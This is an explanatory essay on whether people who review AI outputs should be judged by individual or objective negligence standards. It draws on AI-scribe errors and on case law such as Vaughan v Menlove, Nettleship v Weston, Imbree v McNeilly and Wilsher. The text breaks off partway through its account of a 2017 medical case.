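# Should human reviewers of AI outputs be held to individual or objective standards of care?

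## What is a standard of care, and what do people who check AI outputs do?

A standard of care is the level of care a person must take to avoid being at fault. It comes from negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take the care they owed. Courts have long applied it to drivers, doctors, builders and most other people whose mistakes can hurt somebody. It might also apply to a large new group, the people who review AI outputs. A reviewer checks an AI system's output before anyone uses it, or rates the output so that developers can train the system on the ratings. Lawyers read AI drafts, doctors read AI findings, engineers read AI-written code, and paid raters compare chatbot answers. Some reviewers are much better at this than others. Should the care a reviewer owes depend on that person's own ability, or should everyone doing the task have to meet the same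 standard?

According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a patient in England was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind conditions such as multiple sclerosis, when the test result read "null demyelination". An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the note, had dropped the word "null". Suppose the same error appears in letters at two clinics, each with one doctor who approves letters before they go out. One doctor qualified last year, and the other has practised neurology for twenty years. Both concentrate and spend five minutes comparing the letter with the patient's file, which contains a technical description of a normal scan that contradicts the letter. The junior doctor cannot understand the description, and the neurologist could but overlooks it. Both approve the letter, and each patient starts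 a drug for a disease they do not have and suffers a serious reaction. Were both doctors careless, or only one, or neither?

### Where the question sits in negligence law

Courts have divided negligence into between two and five elements, according to the UBC Wiki, but the usual count is four: duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is clear here, since a doctor owes care to a patient, and so is damage, because the drug injured both patients. To prove causation, each patient must show that proper checking would probably have prevented the injury, and a corrected letter would not have led to a prescription. The cases of the junior doctor and the neurologist could therefore differ only on breach, which is whether the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care.

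*The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching outline of American law from Lewis & Clark Law School, lists the choice of standard under duty because a judge makes that choice as a matter of law. The heading changes little, since under any heading someone applies the standard by comparing it with what the reviewer did.

A claimant must prove all four elements of negligence. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed the wrong of negligence. Likewise, a reviewer who approves a hundred faulty outputs has not committed it if none of them hurts anyone, though an employer might still want to know about the errors.

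### The competing standards

An objective standard sets one benchmark for everyone doing a task, whatever their personal ability. Choi again uses the example of driving, where the law holds a professional racing driver and a newly licensed teenager to the same standard. The benchmark is how people should behave, which may be better than how they usually do, and not knowing a commonly used technique is no excuse. The benchmark varies by task. Choi suggests that a court might hold someone who builds AI models to the level of a machine learning doctorate, but someone who cleans training data only to the level of a high school or college graduate. The law also adjusts the default for some people, including children and people with a physical infirmity. A role standard is an objective standard based on the post a person fills, regardless of their experience, so a newcomer who takes a specialist's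 post is held to what that post requires.

An individual standard of care depends on the person's own ability. It can mean honest best effort, in which case a reviewer is at fault only if she did not sincerely try. Or it can mean the care that a prudent person with the same knowledge and skill would take. A reviewer who tries as hard as she can could still fail the second standard, for instance by deciding alone a matter that she has every reason to think is beyond her.

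Each standard gives a different result for the two doctors. Under an objective standard, the verdict must be the same for both because they do the same task. Both were careless if a reasonably competent doctor approving such letters would have noticed the contradiction; otherwise, neither was. Under the honest-best-effort standard, neither was careless, assuming that five attentive minutes really was the best each could do. Under the prudent-person standard, the neurologist was probably careless, because noticing the contradiction would have taken no extra effort. The junior doctor may have been careless too, because she met a passage she could not read and did not escalate. A prudent beginner would have passed the output to someone more capable instead of deciding it herself. If nothing in the file had indicated that the task was beyond her ability, she would not have been careless under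 this standard.

### Effort and ability

A reviewer can miss a fault because she did not look properly or because she could not have recognised it. The standards mostly agree about the first kind of miss. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an English immigration case, a very junior caseworker drafted legal grounds containing false citations, and the senior solicitor responsible for the case let them go to the tribunal without checking them. Checking whether a case exists takes minutes and little expertise. None of the standards excuses a solicitor who skips that check, so the case doesn't show how the law would treat two people who tried equally hard but differed in ability.

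Some misses fit neither description. Fortune (2025) reported that a London man was invited to diabetic eye screening after an AI tool called Annie produced a medical record that wrongly described him as diabetic. According to the health service's explanation, relayed by Patient Safety Learning, a staff member spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The staff member had the ability to catch the error and used it, but had a lapse of attention at the last step, as everyone sometimes does.

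The dispute between individual and objective standards is therefore mainly about ability. Selbst (2020) writes in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that no theory of negligence assigns liability where greater care could not have prevented the harm. This seems right for faults that nobody could have caught, but it is too strong as a claim about each individual. The junior doctor can be at fault under an objective standard even though she could not have read a scan report however hard she concentrated.

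More effort can also make up for less ability. The junior doctor might need an hour with a textbook to find what the neurologist could see in one minute, so five minutes from each would hardly be equal care. Whether the junior doctor owed that hour depends on how one weighs its burden under the Hand formula, which requires a precaution when its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents.

### Four kinds of reviewer

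The legal position is clearest for the professional who adopts an AI draft or finding as her own, because an error she misses harms her client or patient, to whom she already owes a duty. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement holds that professionals owe reasonable skill and care in using AI, as in the rest of their work, and that failing to test or validate its outputs effectively may be negligent. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the statement's description of what counts as reasonable as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific".

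A duty to the patient does not guarantee the patient a remedy. The law firm Clyde & Co points out that a clinician who reasonably relied on an output that was wrong will argue that there was no breach, leaving the patient to pursue whoever made or supplied the tool. Lawyers are less able to rely on that argument. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI Hallucinations and Professional Liability* (2026), by the barristers James Hall and Mark Erridge, says it is likely to succeed only where nobody could verify the output independently and trusting the tool was reasonable. Hall and Erridge know of no legal AI system that meets both conditions.

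The legal position of people who approve AI decisions is less clear. They accept or override a system's recommendation about someone else, such as a loan applicant, a job candidate or an insurance claimant, who is usually not their client. Selbst lists employment, lending and policing among the uses of AI that are not regulated by tort law, which includes negligence. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, may regulate them. The loss is often purely economic, and courts often dismiss negligence claims for such losses.

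When the harm is physical, the claim tends to be against the organisation. In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), trial attorney Rick Wagner imagines a health insurer whose AI tool flags claims for scrutiny. Company policy calls the tool advisory, but the adjusters have heavy caseloads, managers score them on efficiency, and a flagged claim stalls unless an adjuster explains in writing why they ignored the flag. A claimant waits too long for treatment and gets worse. Wagner thinks a court should ask how the insurer structured the adjusters' work. He distinguishes assistance, where a person evaluates the output and can override it, from substitution, where the output decides the matter regardless of the written policy. His analysis hardly touches on the individual adjuster's own duty to the claimant, which seems doubtful. Individuals can still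 be blamed, however. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls a human operator who absorbs the consequences of a system's failure a "liability sponge", and gives the example of the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018.

A code reviewer reads AI-written software before it goes into a product. If a flaw gets through, the victims may be customers whose service fails, people whose data leaks, or, when the software runs a vehicle or a medical device, people who suffer bodily injury. Choi does not discuss code reviewers, but his points about developers apply to them as well. Negligence claims are strongest for bodily injury and weak for lost profits, with data breaches as a notable exception. The standard of care is also hard to define, because long-standing attempts to agree on reasonable software practice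 have failed and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than the rest. Between businesses, contracts will generally settle who pays. So the code reviewer's personal duty to the eventual victim is doubtful too, and the employer is the likelier defendant, since employers share liability for their staff's negligence at work.

A rater, another kind of reviewer, might compare two answers to a medical question and mark the better one. If she prefers a confident wrong answer, her mark is used in training along with a great many others, and the finished model may become very slightly more likely to give confident wrong answers. She will never meet the user who is eventually harmed, and nobody could trace the harm back to one rating. Choi thinks some courts might accept that even AI developers owe no duty to distant victims whom they could not foresee at release. A rater is further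 removed from the user than the developer is, often working as a contractor, and for practical purposes she owes that user no legal duty.

### Liability, discipline and design

A standard of care can govern more than compensation. Regulators and employers can also use one to decide when to discipline someone, and it can form part of the specification of an oversight process, written before anything has gone wrong.

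Professional discipline does not require an injury. The Upper Tribunal referred the senior solicitor to his regulator without finding that his client had lost money, and it gave no weight to his plea that he was not a "tech savvy person". Inexperience has counted for more when courts decide on punishment. In an earlier English case, *Ayinde*, the High Court found that a pupil barrister's use of fake cases met the threshold for contempt of court but did not start proceedings, partly, as Legal Cheek reported, because she was "extremely junior". The court applied a common threshold to her conduct but let her personal circumstances soften its response. This is harder to do in a negligence claim, where a finding of breach normally leads to compensation for the whole loss. Employers have more freedom than courts, because they can retrain a reviewer or move her to easier work without calling her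 careless.

A standard that serves as a specification sets out whom an organisation should appoint and what they must be able to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as a job for one or more people who monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the Act as a capability standard, which requires that the human be able to override the system and not merely be present.

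A specification can also be plain. The Upper Tribunal changed its claim form for judicial review after the run of false citations. A lawyer must now confirm that each authority exists, that a reader can find it from the citation, and that it supports the point the lawyer cites it for. Anyone willing to spend the time can do the first two checks, but the third takes legal ability.

Raters are subject almost entirely to discipline and specification. A company that hires them can decide what share of faulty outputs it needs a reviewer to catch (the detection rate) and can measure that rate with seeded errors, which are known faults placed among the real outputs. It can drop a rater who scores badly without going to court. Negligence law is only an analogy here, but it is useful because judges have long argued about whether to make allowances for people who are slow or inexperienced. The analogy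 is weakest on fairness to victims, because a court has to divide a loss between two people after the event, whereas a company designing a rating process can choose different raters.

Much of the current interest in human review comes from scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to keep human checking effective as AI output grows in volume and difficulty. One method has a second AI system criticise the first one's answer, so that the human judges the criticism; another breaks a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving every decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping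 as the queue lengthens. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against the evidence, makes this happen faster. When the system is an agent that takes many actions over a long task, nobody can approve each one. More reviewers or better sampling may help with volume, but extra time helps less when the reviewer lacks the ability to judge the work. A rater checking a proof in a field she never studied can work on it conscientiously for a full day and still not know whether it is right.

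## Why does negligence law hold nearly everyone to a common standard?

In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an 1837 case included in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, English judges had to decide whether a man who had done his honest best could still be negligent. The defendant had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that the claimant owned. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire, and people warned him repeatedly over five weeks. When someone advised him to take the stack down, he said he would chance it, and he made a chimney through the hay instead. The stack caught fire, perhaps partly because of the chimney, and the fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

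The trial judge told the jury that the defendant had to use the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking "the highest order of intelligence". They added that nobody could say what ordinary prudence was, because prudence varied with people's faculties. Chief Justice Tindal thought this variation was a reason to reject their argument. Liability that depended on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and so would provide no rule at all. He added that juries had long been able to apply the prudent man's standard to people looking after other people's goods.

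The facts make the case a poor test of the plea. A man of limited intelligence can still understand a warning, and this defendant had insured his stock and decided to take the risk. A jury might have doubted that he was honestly doing his best. He would probably also have failed the individual prudent-person standard, since a prudent man of limited intelligence would have listened to advice. But Tindal's reasoning also covers a defendant whose best really was inadequate, and it became the basis of the modern rule.

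### Holmes's two reasons

The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the common standard its best-known defence in *The Common Law* (1881). His first reason was that nobody can measure a person's powers and limitations precisely. His second, which he found more satisfactory, was that people who live together need everyone to reach a certain average of conduct, even if some find it harder than others. Holmes imagined a man born hasty and awkward, always having accidents. Heaven will allow for his defects, but his slips are "no less troublesome to his neighbors" than if he had been careless. The neighbours may therefore require him to come up to their standard or pay for the damage.

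The first reason, the difficulty of measuring each person's abilities, gets weaker as measurement improves. That is why *Personalizing Negligence Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2016) argues that courts with enough data could set a standard for each person. Better measurement does not weaken the second reason, which is the harm to others. Even if a perfect test proved that the awkward man could not have done better, his neighbour would still have a broken fence.

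Holmes allowed exceptions where a person has a distinct defect that everyone can recognise makes a precaution impossible. A blind man need not take precautions that require sight, though he must consider his blindness when deciding what to do. Holmes would also have made allowances for very young children and, more cautiously, for people with pronounced insanity. These exceptions fit his first reason much better than his second. Blindness is easy to prove and hard to fake, but a blind man who knocks someone over hurts them just as badly as a sighted man would.

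### The learner driver

Learner drivers test the rule well because their lack of skill is innocent and the person teaching them knows about it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mr Nettleship agreed to teach his friend Mrs Weston to drive after checking that her insurance covered passengers. According to e-lawresources' *Nettleship v Weston*, she panicked on a bend and failed to straighten the wheel. He grabbed the handbrake and tried to steer, but the car hit a lamp post, fracturing his knee. The English Court of Appeal held that she owed him the same care as a qualified driver. A later judgment, *Hinkson v Holder* (vLex), records that she was liable for half his damages.

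The three judges disagreed about why a learner driver should be held to the common standard, and the High Court of Australia's *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008) sets out their reasons. Lord Denning said that the learner's "incompetent best is not good enough", but that morally she was not at fault. He explained that judges set the standard high because Parliament had made drivers carry insurance to compensate their victims, who could be compensated only if the driver was liable. Lord Justice Salmon agreed that learners owe full care to people on the road, but thought that a special relationship with a passenger could lower the standard. Lord Justice Megaw found that idea attractive in theory but unworkable, because courts would have to investigate how experienced the learner was and how much the instructor knew about it. The same logic would apply to any passenger who knew that a driver had poor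 eyesight or a bad temper.

Australia's High Court agreed with Salmon in *Cook v Cook* (1986). According to L'Estrange (2012), in *Proximity and the Standard of Care*, a woman with no licence and very little experience drove at her sister-in-law's urging and hit a concrete electricity pole. The court held that she owed her sister-in-law, who was supervising her, only the care reasonably expected of an unqualified and inexperienced driver. It attributed her turn, her steering around a parked car and the collision itself to inexperience, so none of them was a breach. But she had also deliberately accelerated to avoid the pole, which the court thought was careless even for a beginner. The driver therefore lost under the lower standard too, although her sister-in-law's damages fell by 70 per cent because of the sister-in-law's own part in the accident.

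The same court overruled *Cook* in *Imbree v McNeilly*. Paul Imbree had let Jesse McNeilly, who was sixteen and had neither a licence nor a learner's permit, drive a four-wheel drive on a gravel road in the Northern Territory. McNeilly could have driven over a piece of tyre on the road, but he steered right, did not brake when Imbree yelled at him to, then turned sharply left and accelerated. The car rolled, and Imbree lost the use of his arms and legs. The trial judge assessed his damages at more than 9.5 million Australian dollars before reducing them for Imbree's own carelessness.

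Chief Justice Gleeson pointed out that when four lower-court judges tried to apply *Cook*, asking how much of the accident was due to inexperience and how much to some other failing, they reached four different results. The trial judge thought McNeilly was careless to steer around the tyre, and cut Imbree's damages by 30 per cent. On appeal, one judge thought the carelessness lay in swerving off the road, and put Imbree's share of responsibility at two-thirds. Another blamed the acceleration as well, and put Imbree's share at half. The third thought McNeilly had not been careless for someone with so little experience.

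The judges' disagreement is good evidence that inexperience and carelessness are hard to separate, but it is not a controlled comparison. Three of the four judges agreed that McNeilly was liable, and part of the disagreement was about Imbree's share of the responsibility, which judges must also estimate under an ordinary standard. Nobody asked the same four judges to decide the case again by comparing McNeilly with a reasonable driver, and they might have disagreed about that too.

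Gleeson also pointed out that a driver's capacity to take care depends on age, skill, alertness, health, sobriety and temperament, some of which change within a few hours. Allowing for all of them would produce an "infinitely variable standard", and he saw no good reason to single out inexperience. A tourist who has never driven on the left, or across a desert, is inexperienced too. McNeilly may have lacked experience, "yet he chose to drive", and so took on the power to kill or injure people and the responsibility that went with it.

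Justices Gummow, Hayne and Kiefel jointly argued that the passenger's knowledge could not be the basis for *Cook*. Other passengers usually know that the driver is a learner, and other road users can see the L-plates, yet everyone accepted that a learner owes these people full care. *Cook* also meant that a driver could owe different care to two people who suffered the same injury in the same accident, if one of them was supervising. The three judges knew of no other rule like this. The law sets a higher standard for doctors and a lower one for children, but it applies the same standard to everyone they might hurt.

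### The case for *Cook*

Justice Kirby, who voted to overrule *Cook*, also made the best case for keeping it. A pedestrian has no chance to avoid a learner, but a supervisor agrees to sit beside one, usually without dual controls, and knows that the driver is a learner. On this argument, he should not be able to expect more than a learner can give. An older Australian judgment had made a similar point, that a person who asks a blacksmith to mend a watch can hardly complain that the blacksmith lacks a watchmaker's skill. The three judges accepted the example but added that a sensible blacksmith might refuse the job.

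Kirby called the decision a "close run thing". He was swayed by the fact that every Australian driver must carry insurance for injuries to others, so McNeilly would not have to pay the millions in damages himself. Without that fact, Kirby would have found it hard to justify overruling *Cook*. Gleeson disagreed with relying on insurance, because unskilled people hurt others in many activities for which nobody has to insure, and he did not think the standard should change from one activity to the next. The court's own summary, *Paul Anthony Imbree v Jessie McNeilly and Qantas Airways Limited* (2008), reports a majority of six to one for overruling *Cook*, but the seventh judge, Justice Heydon, declined to decide whether *Cook* was right, since McNeilly had been careless even under its lower standard.

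*Cook* still has support in the United States. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential statement of American law, would take a student driver's inexperience into account when the instructor sues. Open Casebook notes that American law takes the same approach to flying lessons.

Even in Australia, what the supervisor knew and did still affects his damages. The High Court reduced Imbree's by 30 per cent because he had seen the tyre but did not tell McNeilly to drive over it, and had never given him the basic advice to do nothing sudden on a dirt road. This seems a better way to recognise the point behind *Cook*, because the judge can consider what the supervisor did wrong without having to decide how a reasonable person who does not know how to drive would have driven.

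Goh (2009), in *Imbree v. McNeilly*, raises a more awkward objection. A court must describe the activity before it can apply an objective standard, and it could describe McNeilly's as driving a vehicle or as amateur driving. The second description would take inexperience into account while still treating all amateurs alike. Goh concludes that the choice of description is a matter of policy and that judges should admit this. He is right that the word "objective" does not settle the choice. The same choice arises for the junior doctor with the AI-written letter, who could be described as approving a clinic letter, a neurology letter, or a letter as a beginner. One reason to avoid the last description is that the patient cannot tell whether a beginner approved the letter.

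### Where the law bends

Courts make allowances for children. They compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and the Restatement treats children under five as incapable of negligence. The allowance ends when a child takes up a dangerous activity that adults usually do. In *Dellwo v Pearson* (1961), a twelve-year-old boy drove a motorboat over a woman's fishing line. The propeller caught the line, and a piece of her broken reel injured her eye. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that a child operating a car, an aeroplane or a powerboat owes the same care as an adult. The court reasoned that someone who sees children throwing a ball can expect childish behaviour, but people can't tell whether a child is driving an approaching boat, and could usually do little to protect themselves even if warned.

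American courts have drawn this line inconsistently. They have treated driving a snowmobile as an adult activity, but in Arkansas firing a high-powered hunting rifle is not one. Golf is an adult activity in New York but not in North Dakota. Australian courts have also been somewhat inconsistent. In *Zanner v Zanner*, two years after *Imbree*, the New South Wales Court of Appeal still considered the care expected of a driver of similar age, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal considers negligence of children drivers* (2011).

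One argument for holding children to a lower standard is that they need room to learn. Adult beginners need it too, but courts have overwhelmingly refused to lower the standard for them. A Michigan court even held an unlicensed student taking a driving course to the standard of a licensed driver.

The law compares a person who has a physical disability with a reasonably careful person who has the same disability. In a 1942 Pennsylvania case, a nearly blind salesman fell into a trench in the pavement, and the court denied him damages because he should have used a cane, a guide dog or a companion. In a 1952 case from the same state, a blind man fell through an open cellar door while feeling his way with a cane, and he kept his award. Both men had to take reasonable care, and their disability affected what that required. These cases concerned care for one's own safety, but the Restatement applies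 the same test to people who injure others.

The legal scholar William Prosser justified this rule by saying that a disabled person "is entitled to live in the world". Jacobus tenBroek, a blind professor at Berkeley, replied in 1966 that the courts had followed this principle only to a small extent. Even if courts followed it fully, it would offer little help to an inexperienced reviewer, because nobody needs to approve neurology letters to live in the world in the way that a blind person needs to use the streets.

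Courts usually ignore mental disability in adult defendants. The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave the traditional reasons in *Breunig v American Family Insurance* (1970): the person who caused a loss should bear it if neither side was to blame, relatives with an interest in a mentally ill person's estate will have a reason to restrain that person, and defendants might otherwise fake insanity. The driver, Erma Veith, believed God had taken hold of her steering wheel, and she accelerated towards a truck because she thought she could fly like Batman. The court was willing to excuse a sudden mental incapacity that came without warning, as it would a heart attack. But Veith had had visions before, and the court held that the jury could find she had been warned.

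The law therefore treats serious mental illness more harshly than Holmes did, and it makes no allowance for low intelligence. People no more choose these conditions than they choose blindness. Blindness is easier to prove in court, which probably explains much of the difference in treatment, but this practical reason does not make the result fair.

### Skill above the ordinary

A defendant's unusual skill can count against him, even though a lack of skill generally does not count in his favour. Under section 12 of the Restatement, skill or knowledge beyond what most people have is one of the circumstances to consider when deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

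The commentary to the section narrows this considerably. If two cars collide and one driver happens to be a professional, that is a matter of luck for the other driver, who was not counting on his skill. Holding experts to a higher standard might also discourage people from becoming experts. The Restatement therefore counts expertise mainly when the activity poses "distinctive and significant dangers", or when the injured person already had a relationship with the expert and reasonably relied on that expertise.

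Courts have applied the idea unevenly. They hold doctors, dentists and engineers to the level of their profession. A Louisiana court expected expert care from a power company's workers because high-voltage lines are dangerous, and a Massachusetts court said that an experienced hockey coach could owe more than ordinary care in choosing his players' helmets. But in 2013 a federal court in Kentucky refused to hold a professional lorry driver to a higher standard, although he had been turning left while using his phone. Reliance explains most of these results, since patients choose a dentist for her skill but other road users do not choose the lorry driver. It does not explain why the Louisiana and Kentucky cases came out differently, because a heavy lorry is arguably a distinctive danger too.

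If the two doctors who approved the faulty letters worked under these American rules, the neurologist's patient could argue that he had relied on her twenty years of experience. The junior doctor could not use her inexperience as a defence. Both might be negligent, but the neurologist could be held to a higher standard.

### Which reasons apply to reviewers?

The argument about strangers in *Dellwo* applies more strongly to most reviewers than to drivers. A patient who receives a letter, or a customer who uses software, usually has no idea who checked it. Unlike a learner driver's car, an AI-written letter carries no sign that a beginner is responsible for it, and the patient could do little if it did. A deployer, however, chooses its reviewers and can find out how good they are. It resembles the supervising passenger more than the pedestrian, so if it complains about a novice's mistake,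 one can fairly reply that it appointed a novice. The same is true of a company that hires raters, since no member of the public relies on any one of them.

The argument from ease of proof applies only in part to reviewers. Tindal and Holmes were thinking of a court that meets a defendant once, after an accident. A deployer can measure a reviewer's detection rate over thousands of decisions, but the rate does not show why she missed a particular fault. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of seeded errors might have missed the fault that injured someone because she could not have recognised it or because she skimmed past it. The judges in *Imbree* had the same difficulty with McNeilly's steering, and better records of his earlier driving would not have removed it.

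Gleeson's remark that McNeilly "chose to drive" is harder to apply to a reviewer who has little choice. A clinic that buys an AI scribe may simply tell its doctors to approve the letters, and a junior doctor who refuses may put her job at risk. Courts may apply the common standard to her anyway. Goh discusses a Singapore case, *Ng Keng Yong v Public Prosecutor* (2004), in which a navy ship collided with a merchant ship and four of the navy crew died. One of those prosecuted for causing death by negligent navigation argued that she was only a trainee. The Chief Justice held her to the standard of a qualified officer, borrowing from the English medical case *Wilsher* the idea that the duty should fit the act a person "elects to perform". A navy trainee presumably has little choice about which acts she performs. But he also relied on her control of a ship in busy waters and her responsibility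 for the lives of people on board and nearby, which would apply even if she was following orders.

People often still have some choice within a task. A junior doctor can escalate a case if she has a more experienced colleague to consult and time to do it. If the clinic gives her neither, the argument from choice applies better to the clinic than to her.

Denning's and Kirby's argument depends on who pays the compensation. An employer or its insurer will often pay for a reviewer's mistake at work, so a court can find that the junior doctor fell below the common standard and compensate the patient without ruining the doctor financially. Insurance doesn't make a dismissal or a mark on a professional record less severe. Their reasoning therefore supports a common standard for compensation but not for discipline, where it matters more that someone may be, in Denning's terms, liable without being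 morally at fault.

A reviewer also resembles a learner driver's supervisor, who watches somebody else operate the machine and has to step in when something goes wrong. *Sweeney (BHNF Bell) v Thornton*, a summary of an application to the High Court of Australia, concerns a sixteen-year-old learner who skidded on a bend at about 70 kilometres an hour, hit a tree and sued her supervisor. The trial judge found him negligent because he had not told her to slow down or taken control himself. The New South Wales Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this in 2011. There was no evidence of a warning sign, drivers could take the bend comfortably at slightly more than 70, and the evidence did not show that a reasonable supervisor would have told her to go slower. The two courts reached opposite results without any dispute about the supervisor's personal ability, which is a reason not to make too much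 of Gleeson's four judges.

The appeal court also distinguished volunteer supervising drivers from licensed instructors, according to Mondaq's *Court relaxes the extent of a supervising driver's duty of care* (2011). It considered it relevant that the law requires no qualification of a volunteer beyond an unrestricted driving licence. In effect, the court applied an undemanding standard based on the supervisor's role. By the same reasoning, a reviewer whose job requires a specialist qualification would owe a higher standard of care than one whose job is open to anyone.

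## Are professionals judged by their own experience or by the post they fill?

A jury can use common sense to judge how a careful person drives, but not how a careful doctor treats a patient. English courts therefore compare a professional with competent members of the same profession. The test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient suffered severe injuries from convulsions during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctors had not given him relaxant drugs or held him down. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that the court did not find them negligent because accepted practice varied at the time. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

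A profession could use this test to excuse its own bad habits. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a child died after doctors did not put a breathing tube into his windpipe. The House of Lords held that a professional opinion must also have a logical basis, and found that the opinion supporting the doctors had one. This limit has mattered in later cases, including one Berz cites in which the court thought it indefensible not to refer a patient for available tests, although the chance of serious harm was small.

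Suppose doctors in many clinics only skim AI-written letters before approving them. A doctor who missed an error might rely on *Bolam* and call responsible colleagues to testify that they skim too. A court could still reject the practice under *Bolitho* if nobody could give a good reason for skipping a one-minute comparison that might prevent a patient from taking the wrong drug.

*Bolam* does not specify which members of the profession a professional should be compared with. A court could compare a first-year doctor with other first-year doctors, with everyone in the same job, or with consultants.

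### The registrar who checked

The closest precedent for a reviewer is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a 1986 Court of Appeal decision. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988*, a junior doctor in a special care baby unit was monitoring the oxygen in a premature baby's blood. He put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, then asked a senior registrar to check his work. The registrar missed the mistake and repeated it when he replaced the catheter some hours later. Blood in a vein carries less oxygen than blood in an artery, so the readings were too low and the staff gave the baby too much oxygen. The baby developed retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that left him nearly blind.

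The registrar was in much the same position as someone who checks an AI output. He looked at someone else's finished work, and he had an X-ray that showed the fault. All three judges thought he had been negligent. They did not find the junior doctor negligent, but they disagreed about how to judge him.

Lord Justice Mustill thought the standard should depend on the post. He rejected the family's argument that everyone in the unit should meet the standard of the unit as a whole, because a student nurse would then need a consultant's skill. He also refused to adjust the standard to the individual doctor, since a patient's rights would then depend on who happened to be on duty. A junior doctor in a specialised unit therefore had to show the skill of a competent person in that post, however long he had held it.

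In *Wilsher*, Lord Justice Glidewell held that a trainee must meet the same standard as his more experienced colleagues. But *Healthcare Professional Standards in Pandemic Conditions* explains that he also expected inexperienced doctors to seek advice from senior ones where necessary, and that a doctor who does so will probably have met his duty. Glidewell thought the junior doctor was not negligent because, although he had misplaced the catheter and misread the X-ray, he had asked the registrar to look.

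The third judge, Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, preferred a personal standard. He reasoned that English negligence law rests on personal fault, and that doctors can learn some skills only by taking a post in which they need them. It seemed wrong to him to blame a doctor for lacking the experience he had properly taken the job to gain. Browne-Wilkinson would have asked what a careful doctor with the same qualifications and experience would have done, which is the individual prudent-person standard. He did not think this should leave patients without compensation, because a health authority might itself be at fault for providing doctors with too little skill.

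Browne-Wilkinson also pointed out that inexperienced people do not always know what the risks are. This is a serious problem for Glidewell's solution, because a novice can ask for help only if she realises she needs it. The junior doctor knew there was a passage in the AI-written letter that she could not understand, so all three judges would probably have found her negligent. But if the letter had contained a plausible mistake that only a neurologist would question, she would have had no reason to ask for help. Browne-Wilkinson would then have excused her, while the other two would have asked whether a competent person in her position should have seen the mistake.

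The House of Lords overturned the decision in 1988 because the family had not proved that excess oxygen, one of several possible causes, had damaged the baby's eyes. The appeal did not address the junior doctor's standard of care, so the majority's view on it survived.

### When asking a senior colleague is not enough

A Scottish case shows the limits of referring a decision to a senior colleague. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *George Andrews v Greater Glasgow Health Board* (2019) describes how a junior doctor, Dr Izzath, assessed Jean Graham and sent her home after telephoning the on-call consultant, who approved the plan. Ms Graham later died, and both sides' experts thought the hospital should have offered to admit her.

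The health board argued that the consultant's approval meant Dr Izzath had not been negligent. It quoted a textbook saying that inexperienced doctors meet their duty by asking superiors to check their work, and compared him to a solicitor who relies on a barrister's advice. The judge rejected the comparison, partly because a solicitor pays a barrister for specialist advice. He also found that Dr Izzath had given the consultant inaccurate information, so the approval was worth little. Any reasonably competent hospital doctor would have advised Ms Graham to come in, and the consultant's approval did not change that.

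This is compatible with what Glidewell said. The registrar in *Wilsher* could look at the X-ray himself, whereas the consultant in *Andrews* had only the junior doctor's description. A reviewer who escalates an AI output should likewise send the output and the records behind it, because a summary may leave out the detail she failed to understand. If the AI system also writes the summary, the summary may repeat the original mistake.

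*Andrews* also suggests that escalation protects people mainly when a question is beyond what their post requires. A doctor who asks a colleague about a scan she cannot interpret is using good judgment. But if she ought to have recognised the answer herself, a colleague's mistaken reassurance may not excuse her.

### Two tasks in one night

The Court of Appeal returned to the standard for junior doctors in *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017). Early one morning in 2003, an ambulance brought a thirteen-month-old girl to hospital with a fever. Her mother had told the crew that the girl was lethargic and her eyes were rolling, but the crew's notes of this never reached the doctor. Dr Rushd, a 25-year-old senior house officer (a junior grade), spent about 25 minutes with the family. She asked an open question about why they had come but did not find out about the eyes. She diagnosed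 an infection of the nose and throat and sent the girl home. The girl had pneumococcal meningitis, which left her with brain damage and profound deafness. Both sides agreed that antibiotics by nine o'clock that morning would have prevented these injuries.

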